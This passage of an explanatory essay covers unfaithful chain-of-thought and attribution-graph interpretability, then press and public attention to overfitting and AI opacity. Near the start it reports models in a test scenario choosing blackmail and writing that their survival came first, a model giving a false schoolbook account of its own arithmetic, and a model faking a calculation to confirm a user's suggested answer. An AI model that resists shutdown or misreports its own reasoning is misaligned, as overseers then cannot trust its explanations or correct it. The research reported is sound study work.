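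This kind of omission could matter when an employer uses a model to screen job applicants. Macar and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, the same résumés under names that suggested a Black or White man or woman. Models almost never mention race or sex as a reason in this task. The name did affect which points the model raised in its reasoning, and some points, such as the applicant being overqualified, made a rejection much more likely.

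A rejected applicant could therefore receive a reason that affected the decision but not learn that the model would have given that reason less often for someone with another name. An employer can find this bias by submitting the same résumé under different names and comparing the decisions, without reading the explanations.

Models can also give reasons that had little effect on their decisions. In a fictional scenario that researchers use to test for dangerous behaviour, four models sometimes decided to blackmail someone and wrote that their survival took priority. Macar and colleagues regenerated the reasoning until it no longer contained such statements, and the decisions barely changed. Removing the sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. A reader who believed the statements about survival would have misunderstood why the models chose blackmail.

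### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In all these tests, researchers changed a model's input text and observed its output. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic instead traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

When the model added 36 and 59, it did two calculations at once. One estimated the size of the result, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

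The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. This method is correct, so someone checking the explanation would find no mistake in it, but it isn't how the model did the sum.

In another example, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user suggested that the result was 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine. It worked backwards from the suggestion and wrote that the cosine was 0.8, because 0.8 × 5 = 4. (With the angle in radians, the true value is about 0.755.) Its chain of thought looked like a calculation that confirmed the user's answer. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to match it. When they varied the suggestion for a problem with the square root of 64, which the model could calculate, it always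 arrived at 8 for the root.

### How to build an attribution graph

The researchers found these routes with *attribution graphs*, diagrams of the internal steps that lead from a prompt to one token of the output. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each one usually responds to many unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore replace the neurons with a larger number of *features*, each of which is inactive most of the time and often corresponds to something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "ends in 6". The method has six steps:

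1. Train a second network to reproduce the output of the original model's neurons using features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest version had 30 million.
2. Run the prompt and record which features are active. Add an *error node* wherever the features fail to reproduce the original calculation, so that the outputs match exactly on this prompt.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones. A contribution is the feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection.
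4. Remove the features and connections that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and errors, and keeps about 80% of the explained behaviour.
5. Examine texts that activate each remaining feature, name the feature and group similar ones together.
6. Test the result by suppressing or replacing features in the original model.

Training in the first step minimises this total:

(error in reproducing the neurons' output) + λ × (penalty for active features)

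A larger λ gives fewer active features, which are easier to read but reproduce the model less accurately. *Sparse autoencoders*, an older tool, involve a similar trade-off. They break down a layer's activity into features but don't imitate the calculation that the layer performs.

The third step is arithmetic. If the feature for "6 plus 9" has an activity of 3 and a connection of strength 0.5 to the feature for "the sum ends in 5", it contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to that feature's input. The total input is the sum of all such contributions.

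Lindsey and colleagues used the last step to check how the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This test changes a supposed cause inside the model and checks the effect, and a stated reason can't be tested in an equivalent way.

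### What the graphs leave out

The second network imitates the original but may work differently. Ameisen and colleagues compared their predictions on a set of varied prompts, after removing the easiest. Without error nodes, the largest version for a small test model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of these prompts. Error nodes make the outputs match on a given prompt, but they are unexplained and sometimes hide the important part of the calculation. The researchers also found that the graphs predicted the effects of a change well over the next few layers but much less well in later ones.

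The method also takes *attention* as given. Attention moves information from one token to another within a language model, and the graphs show what moved but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of features linked to the letter B in the question, but not how it had identified 1945 as correct. Most of the hint experiments use multiple-choice questions, so the graphs may reveal least where researchers have the most evidence of unfaithful reasoning. In the cosine example, the graph also showed the model working backwards from the user's answer, but not why it had used that answer.

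People also have to interpret the features, and they make mistakes. Even for addition, where the researchers could check every pair of numbers up to 99, they at first thought the feature for "6 plus 9" represented any sum ending in 5. Such mistakes are harder to find in topics without a clear right answer.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from those successes. They add that failing to find a problem this way would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

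### Testing an explanation by what it predicts

A diagram of how a model works can be convincing but wrong, just as a model's written explanation can. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, note that sparse autoencoders, like some saliency maps, can produce plausible interpretations of an untrained network. The patterns may come from the input text or from the researchers' own expectations.

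Choices in the analysis can also change the explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) analysed one model's behaviour on one task using thousands of combinations of defensible choices. The most common conclusion, from 41.1% of them, was that many components in the model's early layers produced the behaviour. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that a few components in the late layers did. Two analyses chosen at random disagreed 73% of the time. Some disagreements were only about how many components were involved, but the published shares imply that two analyses would disagree about the layers 57% of the time.

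Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers should treat an explanation as a scientific hypothesis and test whether it predicts behaviour on new kinds of input. These inputs should keep the supposed mechanism intact but remove any shortcut that could produce the same answers. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, similarly require claims about a model's workings to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

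Both accounts of 36 + 59 lead to the correct answer, 95, but they predict different mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. A model that combines the right last digit with a poor estimate could get 85 or 105. Repeated answers that were 10 too high would therefore count against the schoolbook explanation, even without access to the model's internal calculations.

Lindsey and colleagues have some evidence that their account holds beyond sums. The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model wrote 1998, as their account predicts. This was a stricter test than another sum, although they found the example by looking through texts that activated the feature,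 not by predicting it in advance.

Findings about one model also may not apply to others. Biderman and colleagues note that most studies of this kind examine a single model. In one exception they describe, researchers trained hundreds of small models and linked particular attention patterns to how the models behaved on new kinds of input.

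## Whether public debate neglects these problems

Researchers write a great deal about inflated benchmark scores and unfaithful explanations. Critics often complain that the rest of the public debate about AI neglects both overfitting and explainability. This could be true of only one of the two problems, so each needs its own evidence.

### What studies of AI news count

*AI in the headlines* (Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević, 2020) is a content analysis of 254 English-language articles about the ethics of AI, published up to October 2018. It sorted what the articles discussed into 75 issues and counted how many articles raised each one. Prejudice came up in 57 articles, privacy in 55 and transparency, meaning concern about decisions that people can't explain or understand, in 45. Explainability therefore ranked third, ahead of job losses (39).

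Neither accuracy nor overfitting is among the ten most common issues. The tenth, safety, appeared in 19 articles, so any lower-ranked issue appeared in at most 19. But the search only found articles that used a word such as "ethics" or "moral" near a term for AI. A report that a hospital alarm misses most cases might not use such a word, so the sample probably favours explainability over accuracy.

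*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) covers AI news in general, from 27 countries. A language model summarised the harms that each article mentioned, and two researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand. They put 140 under economic risks, 37 under discrimination and 20 under performance, the category for limitations and malfunctions. They put 28 under a category that combined transparency with fairness and accountability.

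On these figures, explainability looks almost as neglected as accuracy. The earlier study differs partly because opacity is prominent when journalists write about ethics but not in AI news as a whole. The counting method also matters, because opacity is often a reason people can't contest a harm, but a researcher who must choose one category for a refused loan may choose discrimination or economic loss. The researchers then tried to have the language model sort the rest of the harms, but it was too unreliable on several categories, including accuracy and explainability, so their totals for all 16,312 articles leave both out.

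Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used broader categories in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). They examined 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Each article mentioned at least one harm from AI, and many mentioned several. Adding up the figures for the six countries gives these shares:

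| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36% |
| Malicious use | 33% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 19% |
| Misinformation | 19% |
| Privacy and security | 15% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control over decisions | 9% |

The fourth row covers unreliable performance and lack of interpretability, but also AI that pursues its own goals or has dangerous abilities. It counts articles about human extinction together with articles about faulty alarms. Within this category, right-leaning outlets in the United States focused on catastrophe and left-leaning ones on unreliability. The 19% therefore shows that failures of some kind are a regular topic, but not how many articles concerned either of the two problems.

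None of these three studies reports a figure for overfitting, and neither does more recent work. *Examining media coverage of ethical dimensions of advanced algorithmic technology* (Vilchez et al., 2026) found that coverage of AI ethics from 2015 to 2020 often addressed algorithmic bias, social justice, privacy and economic effects. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) examined 498 articles about AI in Danish companies and classed 47% as positive. It recommends more coverage of barriers and limitations, but a barrier can be a shortage of money or skills as well as a model that doesn't work.

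The claim that the news neglects overfitting is therefore plausible but untested. To test it, researchers would have to look for articles about systems that did worse in use than in testing, even if the articles never used the word "overfitting".

### A familiar phrase with several meanings

Explainability has a clear advantage in public debate because it has a popular name. *Looking inside the black box* (2025) reports that the phrase "black box" is booming in German public discourse. The researchers randomly sampled eight articles containing the phrase from each month of 2020 to 2022, 288 in all, and found that journalists also applied it to politics, finance and law. They distinguish four uses: as a technical term, for something nobody understands, for something that deliberately obscures its contents, and for concealment with bad intent. Because every article contained the phrase, the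 study can't show what share of AI coverage discusses opacity.

Newspapers also portray AI as opaque without using the phrase "black box". *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) measures the anxiety in 1,682 headlines from European and American newspapers, and treats opacity as part of how they portray AI. Lawmakers have also responded. Europeans have a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, and American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit. Given this coverage and these laws, it is hard to call the problem neglected.

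Public attention may still be poorly directed. The German uses of "black box" cover two of Burrell's kinds of opacity: systems that are deliberately kept secret and systems that people can't understand even when everything is visible. Several of the systems that caused public disputes, including the first Epic sepsis alarm, the COMPAS court score and Dun & Bradstreet's credit score, were opaque at least partly because their owners kept them secret.

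Publishing a simple model like Epic's would remove much of its opacity, but publishing a large neural network would not. When both are called "black boxes", people may expect too much from publishing a neural network, or may believe a company that says its short formula is too complex to explain. So although debate about black boxes is common, the opacity that machine learning itself creates may get less attention than the phrase suggests.

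### Poor generalisation reported as bias

Overfitting has no comparable popular name, but some of the faults that people loosely call overfitting appear in the news as "bias" or "error". One article in Ouchchy's sample mentions digital cameras that mistake East Asian eyes for blinking, which the researchers counted as prejudice. If the developers had tested the cameras mostly on other faces, the fault would be a distribution shift. In the risk categories that Allaham and colleagues used, systems that work less well for some groups likewise fall under discrimination, not under failures and limitations.

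Police wrongfully arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a facial recognition tool matched her to a carjacking suspect. Readers of that story learn, without encountering the term "generalisation", that a system can make a serious mistake about a real person.

Some coverage of bias concerns a different problem, however. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 36% of the articles in right-leaning American outlets, compared with 25% in left-leaning ones. Many of the complaints in the right-leaning outlets were about political slant, including one that a Google model had depicted the American founders as people of colour. A model with a political slant may be doing exactly what its developers trained it to do, so such articles provide little evidence about performance on new data.

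The word "bias" also leads people to look for differences between groups, but a model can be equally useless for every group. Looking for differences was right in Amsterdam, where the welfare model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. It would not have revealed the main fault in the Epic alarm, whose scores rose after doctors had begun treatment.

Journalists also report such failures. STAT obtained Epic's internal documents, Physics World covered the COVID-19 networks, and The Decoder reported on the broken coding tests. These outlets mostly serve readers with a professional interest in health, physics or AI. The Amsterdam investigation reached a wider audience because a national newspaper took part. Someone who reads only general news could still easily miss much of this reporting.

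### Jobs, electricity bills and chatbots in the 2026 midterms

The American elections of November 2026 show what politicians thought voters cared about. AI was a newly prominent issue, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, rising utility bills that people link to data centres, and the safety of children who use chatbots. Hendrix (2026) writes in *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* that candidates now have to take a position on AI and data centres.

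Neither source mentions overfitting, but neither counted speeches or advertisements, so some candidates may still have mentioned a failing model. The first two worries on the list are mostly about AI that works. A system has to work reasonably well to replace an employee, and a data centre uses electricity whether or not its models are accurate. The worry about children also covers AI that fails, since a chatbot can harm a child by giving bad advice as well as by being very enjoyable to talk to.

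The two problems may get more attention after the 2026 midterm election. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask companies how they test models before release and monitor them afterwards. Those questions could expose a gap between test scores and results in use. The firm also expects questions about bias testing, especially where a model's answers match the narratives of foreign governments, again a concern about political slant. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, advises businesses to expect to explain how their AI systems work and what happens when they fail. A company could do this with a general description, without being able to explain any single output.

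Surveys of the public give a similar picture. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages make people care about AI risk, using a sample of 1,063. They argue that concern rises when messages describe nearby harms, such as lost work, damaged relationships or poor mental health. Such tests show which arguments affect people, not what they would name unprompted. In larger experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, participants worried most about bias, misinformation and job loss. Bias and misinformation often involve wrong outputs, so people do worry about AI that fails, even if few would call the problem poor generalisation.

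### What hospitals and scientists check

If the public neglects these problems because it lacks expertise, professionals should do much better. Hospitals are a useful test because those that use predictive models usually have the records needed to check them. Nong and colleagues published a study in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, using a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. MedTech Dive reports that 1,696 hospitals, about 65% of those surveyed, used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data, so roughly 660 hospitals had not. Healthcare Dive reports that 44% had tested for bias.

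The survey relies on hospitals' own reports, and a "yes" may mean little. The federal health technology office, ASTP (2025), found that most hospitals evaluated predictive models in 2024 but fewer did so for all or most of their models. An evaluation can also be misleading. An ordinary check of the first Epic alarm would have included scores from after treatment had begun, which would have made the alarm look accurate. However, some of the untested models only help with billing or scheduling, where mistakes are less dangerous.

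Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* notes that hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had built the models themselves than if they used one from their records vendor. Hospitals using a vendor's model arguably need local testing more, since their patients may differ from those whose data the vendor used. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists several reasons Nong's team suggests for skipping it. They include cost, a lack of technical staff, no financial incentive, underestimating the harm, and a belief that testing isn't required. Only the last two are failures of awareness, so a hospital can understand the problem and still lack the staff to test for it.

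Hospitals tested for accuracy more often than for bias, although discrimination gets more news coverage than performance. Reporting on this study followed that pattern. Healthcare Dive opened with the finding that fewer than half of hospitals check for bias, and so did the summary at the top of the University of Minnesota's announcement, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025). The bias figure was, however, the worse of the two. McDill adds that few people know hospitals use such models for everyday administration, so there can be little public debate about their accuracy.

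Scientists have more training in testing models than most hospital staff, but Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 review found hundreds of papers with leakage, which can hide overfitting. Specialists wrote those papers and, in many cases, reviewed them. This shows that expertise in a field is not enough to prevent the problem, though the review can't show whether scientists neglect it more or less than hospitals do.

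### Proposed reasons for the neglect

Technical vocabulary is the most obvious explanation, and it may explain why the word "overfitting" is missing from the news, but not why the failures would be, or why scientists who know the word still publish leaky tests. "Overfitting" means nothing to most readers, and CNTI's *AI Literacy & Communication* notes that experts have not agreed on exactly what the public should know about AI. But technical terms can spread. "Hallucination", the usual word for a language model's invented facts, is now common in the news. In the hand-sorted sample from 27 countries, the category for hallucinations and other inaccurate content had 54 entries, compared with 20 for performance. Journalists can also describe a failure without jargon, for example by writing that an alarm missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

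Another suggestion is that journalists prefer record scores to doubts about them. If so, coverage should be enthusiastic, but the evidence is mixed. *Disappointment or hype?* found a generally cautious tone in three leading American dailies, and the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes coverage in three newspapers from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil as more critical than assumed. The Danish business articles were more often positive than negative.

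However, an article can warn that a model will destroy jobs while accepting its maker's figures for how well it works, so tone doesn't show how closely journalists scrutinize those figures. *Disappointment or hype?* also found that articles were more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools. This is likely at a launch, because independent tests take time. The Michigan study of the Epic alarm appeared about three years after the alarm's release, and OpenAI published its criticism of SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing that benchmark. By then, the original score is no longer news. This explanation is reasonable, but none of these studies counted how often journalists reported a score and later its correction.

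Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that reading headlines about catastrophic risks from AI did not reduce people's concern about its immediate harms, contrary to the common belief that fear of human extinction crowds out such concern. Their study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, had other participants read headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits. The experiments had 10,800 participants, according to a summary by Hoes quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, so a large effect would have been hard to miss. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not automatically take attention away from present problems.

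This is good evidence against the claim as a description of how individuals think. It doesn't settle whether catastrophic risks take up space in newspapers or time in parliaments, which are limited in a way that a person's worries may not be. The experiments also compared distant harms with present ones, so they did not test whether present harms compete with each other. Overfitting and opacity may lose attention mainly to other present harms, such as job losses and electricity bills.

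Vendor secrecy explains why journalists neglect these problems better than it explains why customers do. A reporter outside a hospital has neither the model's scores nor the patients' records, and few organisations are as open with journalists as Amsterdam was. A hospital has both, and can compare scores with outcomes without seeing the formula, as the Michigan researchers did. Secrecy can therefore keep a fault out of the news, but it doesn't excuse a customer who never checks for one. It can also attract attention, because journalists can report a company's refusal to explain a decision.

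The most convincing explanation is that poor generalisation usually shows up only in statistics. Suppose a vendor says that its model is right 80% of the time, but at one hospital it is right only 70% of the time. A reporter who follows 20 patients there might find that the model was right about 14. That proves very little, since a model that really was right 80% of the time would get 14 or fewer out of 20 about one time in five. With 500 patients and 350 correct answers the shortfall would be clear. The expected number is 400, and the standard deviation is

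√(500 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 8.9

so the result would be more than five standard deviations too low. Few reporters can follow 500 patients, and no single patient's story contains the finding.

A single screenshot, by contrast, can show a hallucination. Woodruff's case alone was also enough to show that her arrest was a mistake, once people compared her with the suspect. The same difference helps explain why opacity has received more public attention than overfitting. When a phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract, she knew that she had not received an adequate reason, and her case alone was enough to bring a lawsuit. She could not know how often the score was wrong about other people. When a sepsis alarm does not go off, the patient's family may not even know that the hospital has one.
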